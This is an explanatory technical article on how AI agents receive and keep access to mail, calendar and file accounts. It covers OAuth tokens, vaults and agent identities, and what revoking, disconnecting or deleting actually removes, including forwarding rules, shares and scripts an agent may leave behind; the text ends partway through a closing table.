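# Persistence and revocation of credentials held by delegated AI agents

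## How an AI agent gets access to mail, calendars and files

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next steps and then carries them out in other software, such as reading a mailbox, moving a meeting or saving a document. To act for a person or organisation (the account owner), it needs access to their accounts at the service that holds the data, such as Google or Microsoft (the provider). The company or software that runs the agent (the agent service) is often a separate business. It uses credentials, which are strings, keys and similar items that the provider accepts as proof that a request is allowed. Closing the chat window or finishing the task changes nothing at the provider, so the access often lasts until it expires or somebody revokes it.

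*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, much like a calendar app or a backup program. Most of the rules below are therefore older than AI agents. Unlike those programs, an agent picks its actions while it runs, often from loosely worded instructions, so an owner who approves the access cannot know in advance everything the agent will do with it.

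### Three routes into an account

People used to let a program into their account by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit how long that access lasts. To shut out one program, the owner has to change the password, which shuts out all the others too.

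OAuth is the standard that replaced this habit, and agents usually use it to connect to somebody's mail or files. The owner signs in on the provider's own page and approves a named application. The provider then issues that application separate credentials, limited to what the owner approved, and keeps a record of the approval, called the grant or consent. Hardt's 2012 text is still the standard in force. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is a draft successor that incorporates later security advice and drops features that proved insecure.

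An agent can also work in a browser where the owner has already signed in, clicking and typing as a person would. When the owner signs in, the provider stores a session cookie in the browser. The browser sends this small piece of data back with each later request, so the provider recognises the user without asking for the password again. The agent's requests include the same cookie. South warns that agents of this kind bypass the controls that providers attach to access by programs. The agent is therefore not limited to a list of approved permissions and can do whatever the session allows. The owner will not find it among the connected apps in the account settings, because nobody approved an app.

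The last route is to give the agent its own account or identity. Google offers service accounts, which belong to an application instead of a person. Each has a generated email address and at least one pair of cryptographic keys. The application signs a request with its private key and receives an access token in return, and no user has to consent. In a company, the application can also request delegated access to some of the organisation's resources. An agent may therefore read company data without employees ever having seen a consent screen, so the administrator has to look for such agents.

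*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures of 21.9% for organisations that give agents their own identities and 45.6% for those that run agents on shared API keys (an API key is a fixed string that a program presents to a service). Both figures come from another publication, so they are a rough indication at best. Shared keys make it hard to remove a single agent's access, because withdrawing a key cuts off every program that uses it.

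One product may combine these routes. An assistant might read mail through OAuth and book travel in a signed-in browser, so the owner has to revoke each kind of access separately.

### Clients, secrets and scopes

In OAuth, a client is an application registered with the provider. Registration gives it a client identifier, which is public. Hardt classified clients by whether they can keep a secret. A confidential client can, usually because it runs on a company's server, and it proves its identity to the provider with a client secret, in effect the application's password. The code of a public client sits on the user's computer or in the user's browser, where others could extract any secret it contained. Hardt and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which clients with their own credentials are confidential and all others are public. However, Google issues a client secret even to some installed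 apps, whose developers embed it in the source code, and says that it is obviously not a secret there.

The client secret belongs to the agent service. The account owner never sees it and cannot change it, even by resetting the account password.

A scope is one named permission inside a grant, such as reading mail or editing calendar events. OAuth defines no scopes, so each provider writes its own, and "access to files" can mean quite different things at two providers. Scopes do limit what a token can reach. In Google's example, a token for its Calendar service does not give access to Contacts. A user can often approve some of the requested scopes and refuse others. However, according to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, apps that a Google Workspace administrator has marked as trusted receive either all the scopes they request or none.

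### One authorization from start to finish

The example here is an assistant that an outside company runs on its own servers. It drafts replies, arranges meetings and finds documents, and it requests access to mail, calendar and files together. The sequence below is the authorization code flow that Hardt defined, with details from Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*.

1. The owner chooses to connect the account. The assistant sends the owner's browser to the provider's authorization page, along with its client identifier, the scopes it wants and the address to which the browser should return. It also requests offline access, Google's term for access that works when the user is not present.
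2. The provider establishes who the owner is. If the browser already carries a valid session cookie, that may be enough, and the owner sees no password prompt.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the application's name, the services it wants to reach and a summary of the scopes. The owner agrees, and the provider records the grant.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code in the web address. The code cannot open a mailbox. It works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
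5. The company's server sends the code straight to the provider, together with its client identifier and client secret. OAuth 2.1 adds a further check called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client invents a random string at the start, sends only a value derived from it in step 1, and produces the original here, so that a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
6. The provider checks all this and returns an access token, a refresh token and a list of the scopes that the owner granted. In Google's sample response the access token has 3,920 seconds to run, a little over an hour.
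7. The server makes its first request, perhaps for a list of recent messages, and puts the access token in the request's header after the word "Bearer". The provider checks the token and its scopes and returns the messages.

The provider accepts a bearer token from anyone who sends it, without asking for further proof. Google lets developers of desktop apps tie a refresh token to a private key on one device, which makes a copied refresh token much less useful, but the access tokens Google issues in exchange are still bearer tokens.

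When the access token expires, the company's server uses the refresh token and its client secret to get a new one. The owner sees no consent screen and need not be online. The server can repeat this for as long as the refresh token remains valid, so one click on a consent screen gives the company continuing access.

Once the assistant is running, the items lie in different hands:

| Item | Who holds it | What it can still do |
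|---|---|---|
| The owner's password or passkey | The owner; the assistant never receives it | Start a new sign-in |
| Session cookie | The owner's browser | Continue the owner's own session |
| Authorization code | Possibly a leftover copy in a log or browser history | Nothing, after its single use |
| Client secret | The company's server; the provider can check it | Prove which application is asking |
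| Access token | The company's server | Open data within its scopes until it expires |
| Refresh token | The company's server | Obtain new access tokens |
| Grant | The provider | Keep the approval in force; the owner can see it in the account settings |

Both tokens are stored on a machine that the owner cannot inspect, so the owner cannot remove the assistant's access by finding and destroying them. (With a desktop app, they would be on the owner's own computer.) The owner can act on the grant instead, and most of what an owner can do about an OAuth connection starts there.

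Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools. The agent signs in to an MCP server, which makes its own request to the mail or file service. South notes that the protocol has not fully standardised this last step and that developers often build their own solution. Whoever runs the MCP server may then hold the tokens for the mailbox, and the owner's account settings may show that operator's name instead of the agent's.

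### Expiry, revocation, deletion and disconnecting

Owners and even product menus use these words loosely, and the differences decide whether an agent still has access.

A credential expires automatically at the end of its set lifetime. When an access token expires, an agent that has a refresh token can continue with almost no interruption. If the refresh token expires, the agent service has to send the owner through the consent flow again.

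Revoking a credential or grant means deliberately making it invalid before it expires. The owner can do this, and *Revoking Access*, a page in an online guide for developers, also mentions developers who withdraw all of an application's tokens and providers that shut down a malicious app. According to *Listing Authorizations*, from the same guide, the OAuth 2.0 specification does not require providers to let users revoke access, though most have a page for it. At Google, the owner opens the account's linked apps page, selects "Access to your Google Account", picks the app, opens "See details" and chooses "Remove access". The same page lists two other kinds of link that are easy to mistake for this one. "Sign in with Google" only lets the owner log in to the other company's product, and "Linked account" gives Google access to the owner's account with that company. Removing either of these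 does not remove the app's access to mail.

When an owner deletes a Google Account, its connections to outside apps are deleted too. But Google states that deleting an account at the outside company does not affect the Google Account, so the grant may remain. Google also warns that an outside service may keep data it has already received, and that the owner may have to ask the service to delete it.

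The owner disconnects the agent in the agent's own settings, and the effect is the hardest to predict because the agent service decides what the button does. The service may ask the provider to revoke the token, and Google has a web address for such requests. If the service submits an access token there, Google also revokes the matching refresh token. But the service may instead just erase its own copy of the tokens, or mark the connection as inactive and keep them. Google's sample program for developers has one link that revokes the permissions the user granted and another that only clears the credentials stored in the program's session, so that the developer can see how the program behaves while the user's permission still stands. Both could look like a successful disconnection to the owner. The provider's list of linked apps is more reliable, and an owner who has pressed "disconnect" should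 check it for a remaining entry.

### Two tools from one company

The company behind the assistant also offers a tool that converts and sorts documents. The owner connected it on another day, through a separate consent screen, and granted it access to files only. The company now holds two refresh tokens for the same account, one for the assistant, covering mail, calendar and files, and one for the file tool.

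Google can combine the scopes that a user has granted to different clients of one developer project, and it states that revoking a token for such a combined authorization withdraws all of its scopes. In this example, the company registered the two tools as separate projects, so the provider keeps two independent grants and the owner sees two entries in the account settings.

The company can then reach the files through two separate grants. The owner has stopped using both products and wants to end their access. If the owner removes only the assistant's grant, the company loses that route to the mailbox and calendar, but the file tool can still read documents under its own grant. If the owner removes only the file tool's grant, the assistant can still reach the mail, calendar and files. Issuing a new client secret for one tool would not change the other tool's credentials.

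## Credentials an agent service keeps after a task ends

Closing the last conversation with the assistant or signing out of the provider's website does not remove the refresh token or the grant. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), an article about Google's cloud platform, explains that a client needs the browser session only to start the authorization. The session may end after a few hours or days, but the client can keep using the refresh token until the owner revokes access or one of the provider's limits applies.

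### How long a refresh token lasts

Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for single-page apps, which run entirely in the user's browser. Each time a client uses a refresh token, it receives a new one along with the access token. In a single-page app, the new token keeps the old expiry time, so the app has to send the browser back to the sign-in page every day, though users usually notice no more than a page reload. For other clients, the 90 days start again with each new token, so a token expires only if it goes unused for that long. Anthropic describes the limit on its Claude assistant's Microsoft 365 connection as 90 days of inactivity, which an assistant that checks a mailbox every morning would never reach.

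Microsoft does not revoke an old refresh token when it issues a new one, but tells developers to delete the old one securely. If an agent service leaves the old token in a backup or log, that copy may still work for the rest of its 90-day lifetime. Microsoft ties a refresh token to a user and a client, but not to a single resource, so a client that obtained a token while connecting a calendar can also use it to reach files if it has permission for both.

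Google stops accepting a refresh token after six months without use. The 2019 article and Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps*, a news report from September 2026, both list this rule. Use means use by the client, so a token that the assistant's server refreshes every night to look for new appointments never reaches this limit, even if the owner has not opened the product for a year. Notebookcheck adds that the permission stays in the owner's account after the token expires, so an app that the owner reopens two years later can work again without a new consent screen.

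Google has other limits that depend on the app:

- One client can have at most 100 refresh tokens for the same Google Account. When it obtains another, Google invalidates the oldest without warning. An owner who has connected the same assistant several times could therefore have several working tokens in circulation.
- If a developer has set an app up for outside users but left it in "Testing" status, its refresh tokens expire after seven days, unless the app asks only for the user's name, email address and profile. Someone who builds a personal agent and never publishes it is likely to run into this limit.
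- Administrators of Google Cloud organisations can make users sign in again after 1 to 24 hours. This also stops outside apps that hold the Cloud Platform scope, but an assistant with only mail and calendar scopes would carry on.

When approving an app, the owner can sometimes limit how long it can access their Google data. Google sends a notice before the access ends, and the owner can extend it from the account's connections page. Where Google offers this option, it is the simplest way to keep an agent needed for only one project from retaining access after the owner forgets about it.

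### Expiry of the permission and timeout of the token

A time-limited grant ends on a set date however much the agent has used it, while the six-month rule ends a token that has gone unused for that long. Hardt's OAuth standard sets no binding rules for either limit, and a client often can't tell which one applies. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the provider report both. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but its intended status is informational, so providers don't have to follow it.

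Under the draft, the provider adds two numbers to the response in which it issues a refresh token. The first, `refresh_token_timeout`, is the number of seconds for which the client may hold the token without using it. The second, `authorization_expires_in`, is the number of seconds left on the owner's permission. In Watson's example, the owner has approved access for 10 days and the provider wants clients to exchange their refresh tokens at least every 7 days:

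| Day | What the client does | Token timeout | Permission left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exchanges the authorization code | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | Uses the refresh token | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | Uses the refresh token again | 3 days | 3 days |

On day 7 the timeout drops to three days because a refresh token must not outlast the permission it depends on, a rule that also applies to access tokens. Watson also describes a client that leaves its first token unused until day 8. The permission has two days left, but the provider refuses the token and the client has to start a new authorization. For the owner, this means an agent that has stopped working may still have a valid permission.

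Permissions within one grant can also last for different periods. An owner might allow sign-in indefinitely but calendar access only briefly, and the draft recommends that the provider report the shorter time. If the provider doesn't report a time, the grant may have no time limit, or the provider may not support the draft.

The client receives the numbers, and the owner sees them only if the provider or the agent service displays them. Watson also suggests a page where owners can extend a grant themselves. The provider would then lengthen the life of the refresh tokens the agent service already holds, and the service would learn of the change the next time it used one.

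### Where the copies are

A developer who builds an agent may never write code to store tokens, because the company that supplies the model offers a store for them. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes one, called a vault. The record for each connection can include an access token, its expiry time, a refresh token and, for some clients, the client secret. When the access token expires, Anthropic obtains a new one. OpenAI has a similar vault. With both, the developer can keep an API key out of the agent's working environment. Programs there receive only a placeholder, and a proxy swaps in the real key as the request leaves. This makes it harder for the agent to leak the key, but doesn't change how long the key remains valid.

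Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault removes OpenAI's copy. OpenAI states that this does not revoke the original token at the provider or stop a session that is already running, and it leaves both tasks to the developer's application. The record of an expired token stays in the vault until somebody deletes it. If the developer replaces an API key, an existing sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs programs) keeps using the old key until the developer starts a new session.

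Anthropic lets developers archive a credential, which erases the secret but keeps a record for auditing, or delete it, which also removes the record. The documentation is less clear about the effect on running sessions. According to the documentation, these sessions continue after a developer archives a vault, but Anthropic also rechecks credentials periodically so that archiving and deletion take effect without a restart. Presumably the session continues but loses its access at the next check, though Anthropic doesn't specify the interval. Developers can also test a stored credential, and the test returns "invalid" if the grant is gone or the provider has rejected the refresh.

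Some credentials end up outside the vault. If a program in the sandbox exchanges an API key for a temporary token, the sandbox receives the new token in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token.

An intermediary may also hold the tokens. Auth0, which runs sign-in systems for other businesses, offers a product for this called Token Vault. When the owner approves access at Google, for example, Auth0 stores Google's access and refresh tokens. The agent can then exchange a separate refresh token, issued by Auth0, for a Google access token, even when the owner isn't using the application. If the agent service erases its own refresh token, Google's may remain at Auth0. An intermediary is also an attractive target for thieves because it stores tokens for many accounts.

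Other copies are stored on the owner's computer. The location can vary even within one product, as it does with Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connection. In the ordinary version, Anthropic's servers store the access and refresh tokens encrypted. Organisations that run the Claude desktop app with models hosted by another company have two other options. In one, according to Anthropic, the refresh token stays encrypted on the user's device, and Anthropic's servers keep no token after each request. In the other, the app contacts Microsoft directly and no tokens pass through Anthropic. An administrator retiring a laptop has to consider stored tokens under either of these options, but in the ordinary version, deleting files from the laptop would not remove the copy on Anthropic's servers.

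scitex-agent-container's *Claude Code credential & settings files*, the documentation of a small software project, describes computers on which all the coding agents use the same login, stored in a local file. The login is for Anthropic's service and doesn't open a mailbox, but it has the same weakness as the shared API keys described earlier, because removing one agent from the machine leaves the login in place for the others.

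### What disconnecting does in agent products

In ChatGPT's permissions menu, the owner can choose whether ChatGPT always asks before it uses a connected app, reads without asking, or carries out low-risk actions without asking. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing these settings does not disconnect the app or revoke access already granted at the provider. An owner who switches Gmail to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but OpenAI will have the same access as before.

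To disconnect an account, the owner opens Settings, selects Apps or Plugins, chooses the app and selects "Disconnect" for that account. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that this stops future access through the account. If the owner has connected both a private and a work account, disconnecting one leaves the other connected. Existing conversations and saved memories also remain, including anything they contain from the owner's mail.

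OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes background tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so ChatGPT can act on the mailbox with no conversation open. Pausing or deleting such a task stops only that task. The owner has to disconnect Gmail to end the related monitoring of the mailbox, according to OpenAI's answers about Google apps. Turning off suggested prompts based on Google data does not affect scheduled tasks.

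A company administrator may have set up a separate index of Google Drive. This index remains when one employee disconnects, and OpenAI notes that synchronisation can continue for other authorised users. The administrator has to remove the index.

None of these help pages states that OpenAI asks Google or Microsoft to revoke the token when the owner disconnects. They say the provider may have its own controls for unlinking, so the owner still has to check the provider's list.

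Claude's Google connection has two similar-looking controls, an on/off switch for each connector in the menu below the chat and a "Disconnect" option in the connector's details. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* also describes how the owner can find the Claude entry in their Google Account and choose "Delete all connections". Anthropic presents this as a fix for connection errors, but it is also the step that removes the connection on Google's side.

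Anthropic lists four ways to withdraw Claude's access to Microsoft 365. A user can disconnect in Claude's settings. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the connector for everyone. A Microsoft administrator can revoke single permissions, such as reading mail, or all of them. People with personal Microsoft accounts disconnect in Claude and can then remove the permission in their Microsoft account. A company's administrator has no control over personal accounts.

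Two applications appear in the Microsoft Entra admin center, where organisations manage accounts and apps. According to Anthropic, they are called "M365 MCP Server for Claude" and "M365 MCP Client for Claude", and restrictions on who can connect have to cover both. The server application's permissions page has one tab for permissions approved for the whole organisation and another for permissions granted to individual users. Anthropic warns that the admin center can't revoke the individual permissions, so an administrator who has cleared the first tab still needs to remove those in the second with Microsoft Graph, a programming interface, or PowerShell, a command-line tool.

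Shortening the list of requested scopes is not enough for the version that runs on the user's device either. Microsoft keeps issuing tokens with every scope that somebody has already approved for the app, even if the app now requests fewer, so the administrator has to remove the consent.

In Anthropic's tests, Microsoft also applied a company's approved-device rules to the device from which the employee first connected Claude, not the device in use when later requests were made. If the employee moves from an approved computer to an unapproved one, requests still pass the check until the employee reconnects.

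Google is both the provider and the agent service for Gemini, and it keeps the controls in two places. Gemini's settings list its connected apps, and the owner can turn each one off there. The Google Account lists the older third-party connections. Notebookcheck points out that an owner who cleans up one list never sees the other. In August 2026 Google announced thirteen more connected apps for Gemini, including services that book appointments and transcribe meetings.

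Mistral AI, a French company, is more explicit about its assistant, Le Chat. For simple connections such as Gmail, disconnecting revokes Mistral's authorization, and Mistral has no stored copy of the mail to delete. For Google Drive or SharePoint, Mistral may index the selected files and keep the index on its servers. It handles that index differently depending on who disconnects.

### Agents with an identity of their own

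Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in shared team channels, connects to Google with its own credential instead of borrowing a person's access. Anthropic advises companies to create a separate Google account for it, which has no access until somebody shares folders or calendars with it. Disconnecting an employee's personal Claude connector does not affect the shared one. If the company uses a service account instead, an administrator must list its scopes in the Google Admin console under domain-wide delegation, a setting that lets a service account reach users' data across the organisation. Google refuses token requests if the entry is missing a requested scope, so the administrator can also cut off access there.

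Microsoft has built a whole system for such agents. Entra Agent ID, generally available since May 2026, gives agents their own records in an organisation's directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Current versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, use it. There are four kinds of record:

| Record | Purpose | Holds credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | Template for one kind of agent | Yes: client secrets, certificates or federated credentials (trust in a sign-in from another system) |
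| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in each tenant that uses it | No |
| Agent identity | The account of one particular agent | No |
| Agent's user account | Optional second account, for systems that accept only users | No |

A company might have one blueprint for a sales assistant and separate agent identities for its North and South American teams. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that when one of these agents needs access, the agent service uses the blueprint's credential to get a temporary token for that agent's identity, then exchanges this token for an access token to the mail or file service. If the agent also has a user account, that account can have its own mailbox and join channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat product.

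An agent identity has no password or secret of its own for an administrator to remove. Compass Security, a security testing company, tried to add credentials directly to a blueprint principal and to an agent identity, but both attempts failed. All the agents made from a blueprint, up to 250 in each tenant, depend on the blueprint's credentials. If another company publishes the blueprint, the credentials are in that company's tenant, where the customer cannot replace them, but the customer can still disable or delete the records in its own directory.

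An agent identity may inherit permissions from its blueprint principal that don't appear on the agent identity itself. To find out what an agent can reach, the administrator has to check both the permissions the blueprint lets the agent inherit and those the organisation has approved for the blueprint principal.

#### Disabling an agent

Disabling an agent stops it from obtaining tokens but keeps its record, so an administrator can reverse the change. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, the administrator opens "Agents" and then "Agent identities" in the Entra admin center, selects the agent and chooses "Disable". The same button under "Agent blueprints" disables a whole group.

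Disabling one agent may not be enough if the administrator distrusts the agent service itself. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal could always create new agent identities, even when the portal showed no approval for this, so disabling the blueprint is safer.

Microsoft's instructions do not specify what happens to the paired user account when an administrator disables an agent identity. The account's tokens depend on the agent identity, so the account should no longer be able to get new ones, but the administrator should confirm this in the sign-in logs.

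An organisation can also block all its agents at once through Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of sign-in rules. One rule covers agent identities, a second covers agents' user accounts, and a third stops people from signing in to agents. Microsoft's instructions tell the administrator to create each rule in "report-only" mode to study its likely effects, and the rule blocks nothing until the administrator switches it out of that mode.

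These rules may miss older agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft tool for building agents, could register an agent as an ordinary application, with at most a tag marking it as AI. Administrators have to find these agents among the organisation's other applications and apply the usual application controls to them.

#### Deleting an agent

When an administrator deletes a blueprint or its principal, Microsoft also deletes the agent identities and user accounts that belong to it. Microsoft warns that the background task that does this can run hours or days later. The audit log then lists each agent as a separate deletion by "Delete Agent Identities Task", with no application number, which could look suspicious to somebody who didn't expect it.

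The administrator can restore the deleted records for 30 days, after which the deletion is permanent. If the administrator restores the blueprint principal before the background task runs, the agents beneath it are unaffected. Once the task has run, the administrator must restore each agent separately. Microsoft says that any agent identities and user accounts that remain when the blueprint principal is permanently deleted cannot sign in, but they count towards the directory's size limit until Microsoft removes them.

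It gives no such assurance for the hours or days before the background task runs. The agents have no credentials of their own, so they should be unable to get new tokens once the blueprint is gone. An administrator who needs certainty can disable the blueprint first and delete it after the sign-in logs show that the agents have stopped.

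## Access an agent can create inside the account

Disabling or deleting an agent stops it from making new requests but does not reverse the changes it made in the account, and some of those changes themselves grant access. If an assistant shared a folder with an outside address in March, the person at that address can still open the folder after the owner removes the assistant's grant in June.

An agent may leave behind a registered credential, such as a password, passkey or API key, which the provider keeps on record and accepts for new access. It may also leave a standing access setting, such as a mail-forwarding rule or a link that opens a file, which sends data out or leaves it open without a new sign-in. Removing the agent's grant generally leaves both in place, so the owner has to look for them separately.

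What an agent can create depends largely on how it reaches the account. With an OAuth grant, it can make only the requests its scopes allow. The scopes for mail, calendars and files cover several settings that grant standing access, but none lets an app register a password or passkey. In a signed-in browser, the agent can open the same settings pages as the owner, including the security page.

### Mail

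An app that can read and send mail can't necessarily change how the mailbox handles mail. At Google, an app needs the scope `gmail.settings.basic` to create filters or change ordinary settings. With `gmail.readonly`, it can view messages and settings but can't change them. Even the widest mail scope, which allows an app to delete messages permanently, covers only mail.

Google is stricter about forwarding addresses and delegates (other people who may use the owner's mailbox from their own accounts). To add either, an app needs the `gmail.settings.sharing` permission, which Google reserves for service accounts with domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace, so an assistant connected through an ordinary consent screen can't add them. When a service account adds a forwarding address, Google may email that address and keep the entry pending until the recipient confirms.

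Domain-wide delegation covers the whole organisation, so an administrator who retires an agent with this scope should check forwarding and delegates in every mailbox, including those of employees who never used the agent.

Gmail filters can also forward mail. An ordinary app can't add a new forwarding address, but a filter may be able to send mail to one the owner approved years ago for another purpose. It is best to check filters and forwarding addresses together.

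Microsoft lets ordinary apps do more. An app with the `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` permission can create inbox rules, including ones that forward messages to another address. Permission to read or send mail is not enough to create a rule. An app needs `MailboxSettings.Read` even to list the existing rules, according to Microsoft's *List rules*, so an assistant that can only read mail couldn't tell the owner whether a forwarding rule exists.

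An app with this permission can create a rule that forwards mail out of the mailbox, even if the app can't send mail itself, because Outlook carries out the rules. An owner might not realize this when the app requests the permission. According to *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite*, a page in an online reference to Microsoft's permissions, it appears as "Read and write user mailbox settings", users can approve it themselves, and it does not include permission to send mail.

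Microsoft 365 can also forward a whole mailbox, separately from the inbox rules. Microsoft's guide to compromised accounts shows administrators how to check for this with PowerShell. `ForwardingAddress` contains a recipient inside the organisation and `ForwardingSmtpAddress` one outside it. If both are set, Microsoft forwards only to the internal address. If `DeliverToMailboxAndForward` is "False", the owner's mailbox doesn't receive the forwarded messages, and the owner will probably notice that they are missing. The guide also tells administrators to list the inbox rules with an option that includes hidden ones, which is more thorough than looking through the rules in Outlook.

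### Calendars

Google describes its widest calendar scope as permission to see, edit, share and permanently delete all the calendars the user can access. A narrower scope, `calendar.acls`, lets an app see and change who has access to the calendars the user owns. An assistant that only arranges meetings can work with `calendar.events`, which doesn't let it share calendars. The assistant could still invite an outsider to a meeting, and the guest would see that event but not the rest of the calendar.

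For each share, Google stores a rule that specifies who has access and what they can do. A rule can apply to one user, a group, everyone in a domain or the public, and a public rule also covers people who haven't signed in. There are four levels of access besides none at all:

- A free/busy reader sees only when the owner is busy.
- A reader sees the calendar, but not the details of private events.
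- A writer sees those details too and can edit events.
- An owner can also change other people's access.

If an agent gave an outsider the highest level of access, that person could grant access to others long after the agent was removed. The sharing rule has no field for an end date, so a share lasts until somebody deletes it.

A public calendar also has a web address in iCal format, which other calendar programs can read. Google says this address works only while the calendar is public, so the owner can disable it by ending public sharing. A calendar can also have a secret address, which doesn't depend on public sharing and works more like a password.

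### Files and folders

In Google Drive, an app that can edit files can usually share them as well. Google lets an app share files if it has either the `drive` scope, which covers all the owner's files, or the `drive.file` scope, which covers only the files the owner uses with that app. Google describes `drive` as permission to "see, edit, create, and delete" files and doesn't mention sharing, although it does in its description of the calendar scope. An owner who reads the consent screen carefully could still miss that the app can share files.

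The choice of scope greatly affects the later check. If the file tool from the earlier example has only `drive.file`, it can share the documents the owner converted with it, but not the rest of the Drive.

An app can share a file with a user, a group, a whole domain or anyone who has the link. Google allows an expiry date, at most a year ahead, only on shares with users and groups. A permission can cover a folder and everything in it, so an owner who finds an unfamiliar name on a document may need to check the folder above it.

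By default, Google emails the people and groups who receive access. It sends no email when an app shares a file by link or with a whole domain, so an owner can't assume that access is unchanged because no email arrived. An app can also transfer a file to a new owner, and Google always sends an email when this happens. The previous owner keeps only edit access and can't remove the new owner, so the only remedy may be to ask for the file back.

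The developer interface lists permissions for one file or shared drive at a time, so reviewing them is likely to be the most laborious part of the check for an owner with thousands of files.

OpenAI lists sharing among the actions of ChatGPT's Google Drive app, along with creating, moving, copying and deleting files. A company's ChatGPT administrator can turn off individual actions, while its Google Workspace administrator decides which scopes the app may have. OpenAI tells administrators to manage existing Google permissions separately, in Google Workspace. If the company turns off sharing in ChatGPT but leaves editing on, ChatGPT should stop sharing files, but its token may still have a Google scope that permits sharing.

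### Notifications sent to an outside address

An assistant can ask the provider to send a notification to a web address the assistant chooses whenever something changes, so it doesn't have to keep checking for new mail. Microsoft requires only permission to read the data, such as `Mail.Read` for messages or `Calendars.Read` for events, so even an assistant without permission to change the data can set up these notifications.

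A basic notification from Microsoft identifies the item that changed, and the app uses its access token to fetch the item. The app can also ask Microsoft to include selected data in the notification, encrypted in a form the app can decrypt, so the app doesn't need to make another request for that data. In Microsoft's example, the data includes the subject, sender, time and a preview of the text.

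Microsoft limits these subscriptions to just under seven days for Outlook mail, events and contacts, or under one day if the notifications include data. The limit for OneDrive files is under 30 days. An app can renew a subscription before it expires, so these limits matter mainly once the app has lost its access.

According to Google's *Notifications for resource changes*, Google Drive's notifications identify the item and can indicate whether its content or permissions changed, but they don't include the file's content. An app can't renew a notification channel and has to create a new one. Nango, a company that helps developers connect their products to other services, reports that channels for changes across a Drive last one hour by default and seven days at most.

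The owner won't find these notifications in the mail or Drive settings. If an app set up a Drive channel for an ordinary user, only that user, acting through the same app, can stop it early. In practice, the owner removes the app's grant, which prevents the app from creating another channel, and lets any existing channel expire.

### Scripts that run on a schedule

Google Apps Script is a service for small programs that run on Google's servers and can work with a user's mail, calendar and files. A trigger can start a script at set times, even when the user is away. According to Google, the script then runs as the user who created the trigger. A company rule that makes users sign in again, for example every 12 hours, doesn't interrupt the script. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that changing the password doesn't revoke the script's access either,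 even if the script reads mail.

A script that an agent writes in the owner's account could continue to process the owner's data after the agent has lost its own access. According to Google's *Enable script authorization and access*, no app can create or change an owner's scripts until the owner turns on access for the Apps Script API, which is off by default. Each app also needs its own authorization, and a grant for mail, calendar and files is not enough. Once the owner has turned the setting on for one app, it applies to every app with the right authorization.

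The owner can check the setting and turn it off in the Apps Script dashboard. The dashboard also lists the owner's scripts with the scopes they request, and has a log called "My Executions", where "Time Driven" means a schedule started the script. Some entries have no function name because the script ran on the owner's behalf but belongs to a project the owner can't open. These may come from an ordinary add-on, but they are worth investigating after an agent has used the account.

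Terminating a script in the dashboard ends only the current run. To revoke its access to data, the owner has to remove the script from the Google Account's permissions page, where it has its own entry.

### What a signed-in browser adds

An agent in a signed-in browser can reach all the settings above without any of these scopes. It can also open pages that Google closes to ordinary apps, such as Gmail's forwarding and delegate settings. The default protection for scripts is weaker against such an agent because it can open the page that contains the switch.

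More seriously, the agent can reach the account's security page, where the owner manages passkeys, app passwords and recovery details. An app password is a separate password for one program. At Google it is a 16-digit code, and only accounts with 2-Step Verification can have one. The program signs in with this code without the second step, and can still do so after the owner closes the browser session used to create the code.

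Somebody who controls an account's recovery phone number or email address may be able to reset its password. An owner who has let an agent work in the browser should check that these details are still correct.

The provider can protect such pages by asking for a fresh sign-in. Google's *Sign in with app passwords* says only that owners "may need to sign in" before they manage app passwords, so an owner can't assume that Google always asks. When Google does ask, an agent without the password shouldn't be able to reach the page. A browser that fills in saved passwords could weaken this protection.

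A browser agent can also authorize another app to access the account, possibly without a password prompt. If the agent clicks "Allow", the other app receives its own grant, which outlasts the browser session. Unlike the browser agent, that app appears in the list of linked apps with its name and scopes.

If the owner is a company administrator, the agent may have been able to change other people's access. Microsoft's guide to compromised accounts has administrators check the user's mailbox, sign-in methods, approved applications and administrative roles. The same checks are also useful after an agent has worked in an administrator's browser.

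### Where to find and remove each kind of access

An agent that still has access could recreate a setting the owner has just deleted, so the owner normally has to end the agent's own access before deleting anything it created. Entries in the table apply to Google accounts unless they name a Microsoft product. "Browser only" means the scopes for mail, calendars and files do not allow an app to create or obtain the item.

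| Access | Permission an app needs | Type | Does it expire? | Where the owner finds and removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail forwarding address | `gmail.settings.sharing`, with domain-wide delegation | Standing access setting | No | Gmail settings, "Forwarding and POP/IMAP": remove the address |
| Gmail delegate | `gmail.settings.sharing`, with domain-wide delegation | Standing access setting | No | Gmail's account settings, "Grant access to your account": delete the person |
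| Gmail filter | `gmail.settings.basic` | Standing access setting, if it forwards mail | No | Gmail settings, "Filters and Blocked Addresses": delete the filter |
| Outlook inbox rule | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Standing access setting, if it forwards mail | No | Outlook settings, "Rules": delete the rule. Administrators can also list hidden rules in PowerShell |
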